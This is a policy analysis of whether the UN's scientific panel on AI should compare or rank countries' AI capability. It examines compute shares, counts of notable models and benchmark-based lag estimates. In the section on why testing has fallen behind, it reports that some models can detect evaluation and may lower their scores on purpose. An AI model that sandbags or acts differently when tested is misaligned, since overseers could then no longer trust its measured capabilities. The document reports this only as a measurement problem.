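In a joint message on the *Preliminary Report*, Bengio and Ressa expressed deep concern about the race for competitive advantage and wrote that it is "leading the world into risks", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. In February, Guterres had cited "growing technological rivalry" as a reason to seek common ground.

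Neither statement names rankings as a cause. For a ranking to make things worse, something like this would have to happen: the UN Panel ranks a country second, and its embarrassed government subsidises its developers and relaxes its safety rules. The leading country then sees its advantage shrinking and does the same.

Each step is possible, but the United States and China do not need a UN ranking to know where they stand, because their companies can test a rival's public models as soon as they come out. A ranking would mainly add prestige to that information. It might have more effect on countries in the middle, whose governments could spend heavily to climb a few places. The effect of publishing the size of the gap is harder to predict, since a follower that learns it is three months behind may speed up, while a leader that learns it is two years ahead may feel able to slow down.

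A less familiar version of the worry does not depend on the two leaders. The UN Panel's members think developing AI has become so demanding that coalitions of countries may have to pool their data, capital, compute, energy and talent. A table that scores each country separately would give a government little credit for its part in a joint model. It might even push some governments to build a weaker national model because the table would credit it to them.

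However, the published shares could encourage a race more easily than a ranking of models could. A government cannot simply order its companies to build the world's best model, but it can raise its share of compute by paying for data centres. The members also gave governments a motive to do so, writing that compute within a country's borders is "increasingly needed for countries' autonomy, leverage and national security" and that major economies are already investing in it. If fear of a race is a reason to oppose rankings, it is at least as strong a reason to worry about the 75% figure.

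### What most governments need to know

Perhaps two of the UN's 193 member states are competing to lead frontier AI, and UN officials have mostly described the UN Panel as a service to the others. After the General Assembly approved the panel's members, Guterres said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel's members promise to "level the information playing field". In the resolution, the General Assembly lists "closing the digital divides between and within countries" among the aims of the Global Dialogue and stresses that the panel's work should inform capacity-building efforts.

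In the launch press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, warned that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind" where institutions, skills and data are missing.

Morse and colleagues had similar readers in mind when they proposed four working groups on subjects "of interest to a wide range of states": capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. The accessibility group would have covered the latest capabilities, trends in AI use and ways of training workers. None of the four was assigned to compare countries' frontier models.

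This is the best documented of the five reasons, because officials have said openly who the work is for. They have not said that these governments have no use for a ranking, but that is a small inference from what they have said. A health ministry in a country without a frontier developer needs to know whether a model works in the local language, whether the supplier can cut off access, and whether clinics have the staff and data to use it. Knowing which country has the best model does not help with access to AI or with adoption, the stage at which people build it into their work. The *Preliminary Report* separates the two and notes that access alone does not create economic value.

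Some governments outside the top two would still want more. A government that depends on an American supplier may wonder what it would lose by switching to a Chinese one. Comparing the suppliers' models would answer that question without a table of countries. Pouget and colleagues also observe that many governments worry most about failing to benefit from the technology or to own any of it. They include China and France among those hoping to build up their AI industries. Such governments would probably turn to the ranking first.

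The argument from access supports publishing countries' shares, though not ranking them. A government that learns that two countries host 90% of the compute in the largest known clusters knows how few countries it could turn to for access. It would gain little from also knowing which of the two currently has the better model.

### The military boundary

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution, an "arduous process" according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The military exclusion broadened during the talks. The second revision of the United Nations text used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July 2025, the draft included the much broader limit that appears in the final text.

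None of these texts mentions comparisons between countries, so any argument against rankings has to be inferred from them. That argument is strong against an index of overall national AI power, but weak against a table of countries' best scores in mathematics or translation.

Even within the UN, people have understood the limit differently. At the February press conference, a journalist asked Guterres about the use of AI in Gaza. Guterres called "the weaponization of AI" a major concern and said he hoped the UN Panel would clarify what was happening. The Panel members' strict reading of their mandate ruled that out.

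The military exclusion is unlikely to explain why the members published shares of compute by country but science exam scores without countries. Compute is more closely tied to military power than exam scores are, so if that were the test, shares of compute would have been among the first figures left out. The 500 clusters include public as well as private ones, and some may do defence work. The members themselves connect domestic compute with national security.

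### Why shares might pass where a ranking would not

A defender of the present practice still needs a principle that allows shares but not a ranking, and Ressa may have supplied one. The National reported that she told reporters the UN Panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Experts can agree fairly easily on how many models in a published list are American and how many are Chinese, even if they have doubts about the list. They will find it harder to agree on how many months one country is behind another, because that estimate requires much more from the data.

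A consensus rule is a better explanation for omitting the size of the gap between the two leading countries than for omitting their order. Most experts in mid-2026 would probably have agreed that the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the members did not have to endorse every point. They could have stated the order in one sentence, and many readers will have inferred it from the shares anyway.

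The case for leaving that sentence out rests on the fear of disputes and the wish to keep both powers involved, and the link between these reasons and rankings is an inference. Both reasons are much stronger against a league table of thirty countries. Most of the margins between countries would be small, and dozens of governments would have grounds to complain about a number that few of them had any use for.

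## The case for comparable national figures, and the case against counting by country

Some critics of the present practice want international bodies to compare countries more systematically, so that governments stop guessing about one another. Others think the UN Panel already pays too much attention to countries and should look at companies instead.

Several critics have argued for the focus on companies, but no researcher or official appears to have asked an international panel to publish a capability score for each country. The closest proposals each include part of that idea.

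### Proposals that come close

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but much faster. It would pool data on AI spending, geography and uses, keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and publish an annual report. They argued that more serious regulation requires shared knowledge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), urged the British government to work with others on "global comparative monitoring", and suggested making companies disclose information such as their compute.

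A more recent proposal would have the UN Panel use results for individual countries. In an article for The Global Observatory in September 2025, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of United Nations University asked how anyone could tell whether AI policies work without comparing levels of risk from year to year. She described two ways to get national results. An outside body could use the same measures to assess every country, much as a UN-backed system grades food insecurity in vulnerable countries on a five-level scale. Or each government could assess itself and report to the UN, as governments do on epidemic risks. She suggested that existing observatories, including those of UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), could do the outside assessments for as many countries as possible. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries.

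Fournier-Tombs had in mind the risks AI poses within each country, not the strength of its developers. Outside assessment would probably work better than self-assessment for frontier capability. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares developers' own test scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. A table that governments compiled from their companies' announcements would contain the same inflation.

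Morse and colleagues proposed that a working group on capabilities and risks publish a report, an update six months later, and extra reports on urgent topics.

The OECD already compares countries by compute. Its *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* counts the cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) that major providers run in each place, and groups economies by the AI compute available there. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* reports that the OECD's pilot covered nine providers and found that the United States and China host most of the AI compute. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a related count by academic researchers, who found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training AI.

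| Proposal or project | Who would publish | What | How often | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulgan and colleagues | A new Global AI Observatory | Spending, geography, uses, major systems | Yearly report | Capability by country |
| Morse and colleagues | A working group of the UN panel | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Every six months | Countries |
| Fournier-Tombs | The UN Panel, with OECD or UNESCO data | AI risk in each country | Yearly | Frontier capability |
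| OECD | The OECD | Public cloud compute in each economy | Pilot, to feed a planned index | Models |

A full proposal could combine these. Twice a year, the UN Panel would list the countries with developers near the frontier. For each country, it would give the best independently measured score on a few named tests, the date, the margin of error and the estimated lag behind the leader. Another organisation would have to supply the scores, since the Panel cannot run tests itself.

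The OECD's use of categories suggests a milder version, in which a panel would not rank countries but put them in bands, such as "within six months of the frontier", "within two years" and "no comparable model". Bands would end disputes over fifth and sixth place, though governments just below a boundary would still complain. The comparison that interests the most people is between the United States and China, and bands would reveal little about it if both countries fell into the top one.

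### Governments that act on guesses

The practical argument for publishing is that governments already base decisions on estimates of the gap, and many of these estimates are poor. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* called China's progress towards frontier models "one of the biggest unknowns" in AI security. A new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had just impressed people in Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at work that an AI system does largely by itself. The American government was still debating how Anthropic should release two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

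*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the size of the American lead as an open research question. It argues that any strategy that relies on keeping a lead needs an accurate picture of other countries' progress. Its indicators include test scores, the compute available to Chinese companies, China's chip production and chip smuggling. Another question it covers is how likely Chinese projects are to obtain American models' parameters by buying them, stealing them or downloading them after an open release. This argument supports measuring progress but not necessarily publishing the results, because an intelligence agency could do most of the work and keep its findings secret.

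The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an argument for publishing comparable national figures. American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, when it had far fewer. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares this with current claims about Chinese AI and says that officials hide or ignore evidence to the contrary. A public estimate from a body that neither side controlled would have been harder to hide or ignore. However, such a body would have needed Soviet help to count the missiles. Anyone can test a Chinese model once it is public, but testing an unreleased one is more likely to require the developer's help.

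Estimates of countries' shares of compute can differ widely. The UN Panel gives the United States 75% and China 15%. A white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese government, gives China about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%, as cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025).

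Both figures could be right, because the UN Panel counted only the 500 largest known AI clusters and the Academy's total probably includes many smaller sites and weaker chips. But a negotiator from either country could cite a respectable source showing that their own side was ahead. An international body could publish the two estimates together and explain the difference without ranking the countries. This may be the easiest part of the case to accept, since it requires only the synthesis that the General Assembly already ordered.

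SPAR's comparison of model capability puts the American lead between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the method. SPAR concludes that the evidence does not support confident claims about the gap in either direction, and warns that export controls based on a particular estimate could have unintended consequences. This uncertainty is a reason to have someone check the estimates, but also to distrust a single official number. A panel following SPAR's advice would have to publish the range, which politicians could then quote selectively.

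### A baseline for negotiations

Supporters of publication can also cite talks on slowing or limiting AI. The Chinese and American heads of state agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has suggested that the American side seek five results from a dialogue on pacing, including a working group in which each side explains how it uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of development.

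A limit on capability restricts only the countries close to it. Suppose two governments discuss a ban on models that score above 90 on some test. If both have models at 88, both give something up. If one is at 88 and the other at 70, the leader makes nearly all of the immediate sacrifice. Governments that disagree about how their models compare will therefore disagree about whether the deal is fair, even if they agree about the danger.

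But two governments could also establish this baseline by exchanging test results directly, without the UN, and there are security reasons to keep the exchange private. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that companies disclose early signs of dangerous capabilities to government AI safety institutes, under controls that match the risk, because careless sharing could spread those capabilities or intensify a race between developers. A score alone reveals much less than a technical finding, but a rival could still learn from it that a capability is possible.

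A private exchange between the two leading powers would also leave out most of the world. Fudan University describes the UN Panel's task as producing "a factual baseline that all countries can refer to". A published comparison fits that description better than a confidential one, although Fudan was not asking for a ranking.

### Companies, chips and clouds

Critics who focus on companies think better national figures would only make a misleading picture more precise. Some of their evidence comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Private companies produced 91% of notable models, and the panel concludes from this that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". A country could therefore rank first even if its government had little say over the models that put it there.

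In their joint message on the *Preliminary Report*, reported by Media Rights Agenda, co-chairs Bengio and Ressa wrote that "a handful of companies and a handful of governments" make the most consequential decisions about humanity's future. Critics of counting by country can cite the mention of companies, but the phrase gives governments an equal place. The co-chairs also expressed a concern about countries themselves, writing that the sovereignty of most nations is at stake.

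The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group in Southeast Asia, objects to any comparison by country. In its statement on the *Preliminary Report*, it argues that comparing states hides who benefits, namely a few corporations and their shareholders. It says that a call-centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service agent in London have more in common with each other than with the owners of the AI company that replaced them both. A table of national figures would count those two workers separately and group shareholders with laid-off workers from the same country. The foundation wants the UN Panel to make ownership and the business model of large technology companies its central finding.

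Some of this criticism is unfair to the UN Panel, whose members wrote that the inputs to AI are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" and named several of the companies. But they did not examine who owns these companies. The foundation also notes that the panel admits it remains unresolved who captures the surplus from AI.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, is more concerned with dependence. He imagines a country whose own companies build data centres there that still run on Nvidia chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, and OpenAI models. The country has more AI capacity but may not have more control over AI. McNeil argues that the UN Panel sees the problem as countries being left out of the global AI economy, so it proposes bringing more of them in, which gives the dominant companies more customers.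 He makes the same objection to the proposed Global Fund on AI if it relies on those companies for money, models or compute.

Work on the Global Majority reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of countries that depend on others. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use that term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. They write that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other nations have to follow, whatever their own needs. These countries would learn little from a ranking about how to gain a voice in such decisions.

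Okolo and Raji still use national statistics. They cite figures that give China 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, almost the reverse of the two countries' shares of compute as reported by the UN Panel. They also argue that leading companies and their home countries reinforce each other's power. Researchers in the Global South do not object to country indexes as such either. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* describes its Global Index on Responsible AI, which has more than 100,000 data points, as one of its main projects. The index covers human rights and governance, not the strength of models.

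### Two different objections to national figures

The complaints about dependence and ownership need different remedies. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes three ways to assign compute to a country: by the location of the data centre, by the nationality of its owner, and by the nationality of the company that supplied its chips. A data centre in Nairobi that Microsoft owns and fills with Nvidia chips would be Kenyan by the first method and American by the other two.

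The UN Panel used only the first of the three figures. Publishing all three would answer much of McNeil's complaint about dependence while still listing countries in the table. It might also make governments that have bought "sovereign" AI from foreign suppliers less enthusiastic. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such packages, from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others, can increase domestic control but often shift a country's dependence rather than end it.

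The Manushya Foundation objects to grouping by country at all, so no table of countries would satisfy it. A table of companies would not go far enough either, because it would not show who the companies' shareholders are. The foundation also demands that the UN constrain large technology companies. A non-prescriptive panel cannot recommend that, but it could publish data on who owns those companies.

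### What the three views say to one another

Supporters of national figures can reply that companies are less independent than the 91% figure suggests. Washington's debate over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned whether and how a private company could release its own product. If a government can delay a release, the company's nationality matters to everyone waiting for the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that major powers increasingly see frontier AI as a national security priority. Governments also impose export controls and sign treaties, which companies cannot do.

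Open-weight models are a good argument against counting by country. SPAR points out that once a Chinese company releases one, people everywhere have access to its capability whichever country leads, and the question becomes what safeguards the model has. This applies less to countries without the hardware to run a large model, and not at all to models whose developers keep the parameters private.

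As a possible compromise, a panel could publish a table of companies with each developer's best score and the location of its headquarters. Readers could easily turn the table into a national ranking, so people who oppose ranking countries would still have most of the same objections. Governments would face somewhat less criticism for a poor result, since it would belong to a company, but this would help little in a country with only one frontier developer.

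The fear that a ranking would feed a race is a harder objection to national figures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. A yearly UN table comparing the United States and China could help spread that story.

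Supporters of publication would say that accurate figures could discredit an exaggerated story, as accurate missile counts might have done. This works only if the accurate figures are less alarming than the story. The missile gap was a false alarm, but the gap in AI may be small, and SPAR cites game-theoretic models in which closely matched teams spend less on safety. Test scores also measure the progress of a country's developers, not the intentions of its government. China could be a few months behind because it is racing, or because its companies are good at making commercial products.

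### Where the three views part

Four questions separate the views. Some of the answers in this table are implications of a view rather than anything its supporters have written.

| Question | Describe concentration only | Publish national figures | Focus on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure national standing? | Not well enough for an official order | Well enough for ranges or bands | Perhaps, but the scores belong to companies |
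| Could a panel agree on a ranking? | Probably not without a damaging dispute | Yes, if it can record dissent | Agreement would not make it useful |
| Would the leading powers stay involved? | A ranking is not worth the risk | They need a baseline for their own talks | Access to companies matters as much |
| Does silence keep a panel neutral? | Largely | No, because rival estimates go unchecked | No, because counting by country already takes a side |

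Measurement matters most to people who want national figures, since without it they have nothing to publish. Better tests would not settle the matter for their opponents, because someone who fears a race or a diplomatic quarrel could oppose even a ranking they accepted as accurate.

Agreement depends on the procedure as well as the evidence. Morse and colleagues proposed a council where governments could add dissenting footnotes to the main report, but would need a two-thirds majority to change its text. A disputed gap could then stay in the report, with the objections printed below it. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, however, argues that international bodies built on representation and consensus are poorly suited to a technology that changes this fast. If so, a ranking might be out of date by the time members agreed on it.

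The government of a leading power can stay in an assessment and still withhold information the assessment needs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) observes that a state in the lead may refuse to cooperate if it thinks its rival would use the cooperation to catch up. This would be more of a problem for a panel that wanted unpublished test results than for one that relied on models already available to the public.

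McNeil argues that even deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions, so a panel cannot become neutral by sticking to evidence. This is true of every way of presenting the subject, including his own, but it does not mean that all choices are equally provocative. A panel that declines to say which country is first will usually offend fewer governments than one that says it. The UN Panel did not rank countries, but it still chose between competing claims about national strength by printing the 75% and 15% figures without mentioning the Chinese estimate that reverses the order.

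## Whether national standing can be measured well enough

The Chinese estimate that put China ahead of the United States in AI compute was already out of date when the UN Panel left it out. In January 2025, eighteen months before the *Preliminary Report*, the institute that produced it had published a new edition that ranked the United States first. The Panel's own compute figures are also old, dating from March 2025, and come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's large AI systems. The figures for notable models are newer and more reliable, but they do not measure how good the models are.

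### How a model enters the count

The Panel took its counts of 59 American and 35 Chinese models from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which uses Epoch AI's database. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, for reasons such as an advance in the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list does not include every model.

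A model counts towards a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there. A paper with authors in Beijing and Illinois adds one model to the totals for both China and the United States. For 2025, Stanford HAI's chart gives the United States 59, China 35 and South Korea 8, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These add up to 107, but Stanford HAI's count by sector, from the same database, comes to only 102, so at least five of the 107 must be repeats.

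The Panel's figure of 13 models for the rest of the world equals the sum of the six smaller bars in that chart, which shows only some places. Hong Kong has its own bar, so the Panel in effect counted it outside China. Taiwan has no bar. South Korea is clearly third, with eight models to the next place's one, and the Panel could have named it with little risk of dispute.

The nationality rule works badly for companies that announce a model without an ordinary research paper. Google released 14 notable models in 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London, yet the United Kingdom gets credit for only one model in total.

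Frequent releases also raise a country's count. Alibaba has 11 entries for 2025, Anthropic seven and DeepSeek four, but Anthropic's best model led Stanford HAI's performance comparison in March 2026.

### Fifty models or fifty-nine

Press accounts of the same index give different numbers. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models, and United Nations University gives the same counts. These match the first version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which used a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February. The revised edition uses a copy from 22 April, so two UN bodies have published different counts from the same annual report.

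Over those ten weeks, the number of models for 2025 rose by seven, from 95 to 102, while the country totals in the chart rose by 18, from 89 to 107, probably because Epoch's staff had assigned countries to models already in the database.

The shares hardly changed. The United States had 56% of the country total in February and 55% in April, and China had 34% and then 33%. Either version is reliable enough to show roughly how notable models divide between the two countries.

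Trends are less reliable. The Next Web compared China's count of 30 with the 15 that the previous year's index gave for 2024, and wrote that the count had doubled. Stanford HAI wrote that the number of new models fell in every major region. The two statements conflict because Epoch keeps adding older models, so the count for 2024 has grown since Stanford first published it. A panel that compared each year's published figure with the previous year's would report growth that partly reflects late entries.

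### How a cluster is found

The compute shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used automated Google searches, existing lists and manual searches to find systems. Their main sources were company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch's database of notable models. A system qualified if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it started running, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

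This produced 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues then removed planned systems, possible duplicates, systems below the threshold and some uncertain cases, which left 470 for calculating the country shares. The UN Panel's phrase "500 largest-known" clusters is therefore imprecise. The study covers about 500 systems that started in 2019 or later, and its dataset draws on the Top500 list but is separate from it.

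The low coverage matters more than the label. If the dataset holds a fifth of the world's capacity, the top of the researchers' range, the American systems in it are 15% of the world total. The 80% of capacity outside the dataset could be in any country, so the American share could mathematically be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The 75% figure therefore depends on the missing systems being distributed much like the known ones.

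Pilz and colleagues think their data are good enough to compare countries, though their coverage of individual companies is very uneven. They found 43% of Meta's reported chips, under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. In China, they found 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. They found about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

Their coverage of China is better than those company figures suggest, because they could include a system with a reported performance even if its chips were unknown. Their Chinese total was between 10% and 20% of the market research firm IDC's estimate in each year from 2020 to 2024. They found no reliable national total for any other country, so nobody has checked the American coverage in the same way.

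If coverage in each country could be anywhere between 10% and 20%, the true American lead could be as low as 2.4 to 1 or as high as 9.6 to 1. The United States comes first in both cases, but the largest possible lead is four times the smallest.

A single machine can also change the national shares. Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI, held more than a fifth of the known American computing performance. Without it, the American share would fall from 75% to about 70%, and China's would rise from 15% to about 19%.

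Even the unit matters. Chips do more calculations per second when they use less precise numbers. In the 16-bit format, which Pilz and colleagues use for the shares, the American total is about five times the Chinese one. They also convert each system into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, using the least precise format that the system supports, which favours newer chips. This gives 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, or nearly 8 to 1. (They write "almost 9 times", perhaps because they rounded the totals.)

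Chinese secrecy is a further problem. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list in 2022, after American sanctions on several of its supercomputer builders. Companies that hold smuggled chips have an obvious reason not to disclose them. Official Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and some give one figure for a whole zone of data centres. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but they could not tell whether this was real or came from gaps in their data.

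The data are also old for such a fast-growing field. According to Stanford HAI, the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million H100s by the end of 2025. The American, Chinese and European Union systems in the dataset equal about one million H100s, so the Panel based its shares on roughly 6% of the compute that existed six months before it published them. However, more recent estimates also show the United States ahead. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of global AI compute and China 15%, and an estimate from the research organisation RAND that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

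### The estimate that put China first

The figures of 39% for China and 31% for the United States first appeared in September 2023 in *中国算力发展指数白皮书 (2023 年)*, a white paper on China's computing power from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute. They describe 2022 and cover only what CAICT calls "intelligent" computing power, meaning that of servers built for AI.

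CAICT used server shipments instead of looking for clusters. For each of the previous six years, it multiplied the number of AI servers shipped by their average performance, then added the results. Its total for the world was 451 exaflops, of which China had 178.5. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The method includes small installations that Pilz and colleagues would exclude, and it counts servers even if they have never been switched on.

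China led in only one of the white paper's categories, and it lost that lead in the next edition, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025).

| CAICT's category | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | China 39%, US 31% | US 43%, China 33% |
| General-purpose servers | US 35%, China 27% | US 36%, China 28% |
| Supercomputers | US 47%, China 25% | US 54%, China 20% |
| All computing power | US 34%, China 33% | US 41%, China 31% |

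In the later edition, CAICT says that the United States overtook China in AI computing. Its percentages imply that American capacity rose from about 140 to 376 exaflops in one year, while China's rose from 178.5 to 289.4. American companies were buying large numbers of Nvidia's H100s in 2023, which would explain much of the jump. The 39% and 31% figures are now out of date, and their absence from the *Preliminary Report* is not a sign of bias.

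CAICT's later figures still differ greatly from the Panel's. CAICT puts the American lead in AI servers at 1.3 to 1, while the Panel puts the lead in large clusters at 5 to 1. Both could be right if China's AI servers are spread across many smaller installations. Some of those installations may also be little used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) reports that the load on China's AI computing centres varies widely, and that those led by local governments or state-owned platforms in particular need to deliver more value.

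Chinese sources do not agree about China's AI computing power either. The industry ministry counted 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). IDC's figure for the same year, which Pilz and colleagues used for their check, is 725 exaflops, about eight times as much. Pilz and colleagues found 146 exaflops in publicly reported clusters alone, which is more than the ministry's national total. Differences in numerical precision probably explain much of the gap, since IDC's figure is for 16-bit calculations and CAICT describes the ministry's total for the previous year as 32-bit. A panel that took one country's figure from a ministry and the other's from IDC could get the ratio between them wrong by a factor of several.

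### One question, several answers

Suppose a minister asks how far the United States is ahead of China in AI. The published figures offer at least these answers.

| Measure | US compared with China | Date | How a country gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1.7 to 1 | 2025 | An author's institution is there |
| Compute in known large clusters | 5 to 1 | March 2025 | The machines are there |
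| Computing power of AI servers | 1.3 to 1 | 2023 | Suppliers shipped the servers there |
| Performance of the best model | 2.7% ahead | March 2026 | The developer is based there |

In Stanford HAI's data, which country leads depends on the measure. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, though this leaves out the Chinese government's investment funds. China is ahead in publications, citations and patents.

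Each row of the table defines a country's AI differently. If a Chinese company trains a model on machines it rents in Virginia, the model counts as Chinese and the compute as American. If a laboratory in Beijing belongs to an American company, its model may count for both countries in the first row but only for the United States in the last. No row counts authors by citizenship, so a Chinese citizen working in California adds to the American total. A single index of national standing would have to choose one rule, and any choice would favour some countries over others.

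The ratios also measure different stages of the work. Compute is an input, and five times as much of it does not make a model score five times as high. The American companies may put only part of their extra compute into their best model and use the rest to serve more customers or run more experiments. The performance comparison is also a year newer than the figures for large clusters.

The 2.7% is the hardest to interpret. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the 2026 figure comes from the same kind of ratings, with the best models at about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 times out of 100. The Next Web instead treats the figure as a lead of under three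 percentage points, like a difference in test scores.

The zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted votes, but it would reduce the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the size of the lead, and a panel would do better to report the expected share of votes.

Fudan University's centre on AI governance repeats the 2.7% figure in its account of the index and warns against judging real-world capacity by single benchmark results.

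### Tests that no longer separate the best models

The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists reasons why testing has fallen behind. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can detect when they are being tested and could lower their scores on purpose or because a person told them to. Each of these problems could distort a comparison of countries as easily as a comparison of companies.

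The choice of tests can affect how countries compare. In April 2026, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The scores below compare that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
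| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The American model leads by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and 35 points on the last three. Depending on which tests they chose, an analyst could use this table to show that China had caught up or that it was far behind.

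The small differences on the mathematics tests mean little, since no model can score above 100%. A ceiling is a weaker explanation for FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, where the two models still fail between 19% and 26% of the tasks. Developers may have trained their models on publicly available material from those tests, but they could not easily have done so with ARC-AGI-2's questions or PortBench, which are not public. DeepSeek's model may also be weaker at puzzles and at long practical tasks such as hacking. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

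The measured difference also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so the single hacking test counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Measured in percentage points, the average difference is 20 if every subject counts equally and 14 if every test does. Either choice can be justified. A government worried about cyberattacks would want hacking to count for a lot, while a ministry of education probably would not.

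### Two months or eight

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. To get there, it first put the models on a common scale with a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the probability of success is

p*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

For its chart of progress over time, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This method gives each model one score, even though some tasks are much harder than others. CAISI rescaled the scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success.

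GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American model would succeed about 93% of the time.

The lag in months is the time since the release of an American model with similar performance, so it can change with the choice of tests. CAISI found that, on the tests it chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

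There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, gave the models the same budgets and software tools, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and CAISI built two of the three tests with the widest differences.

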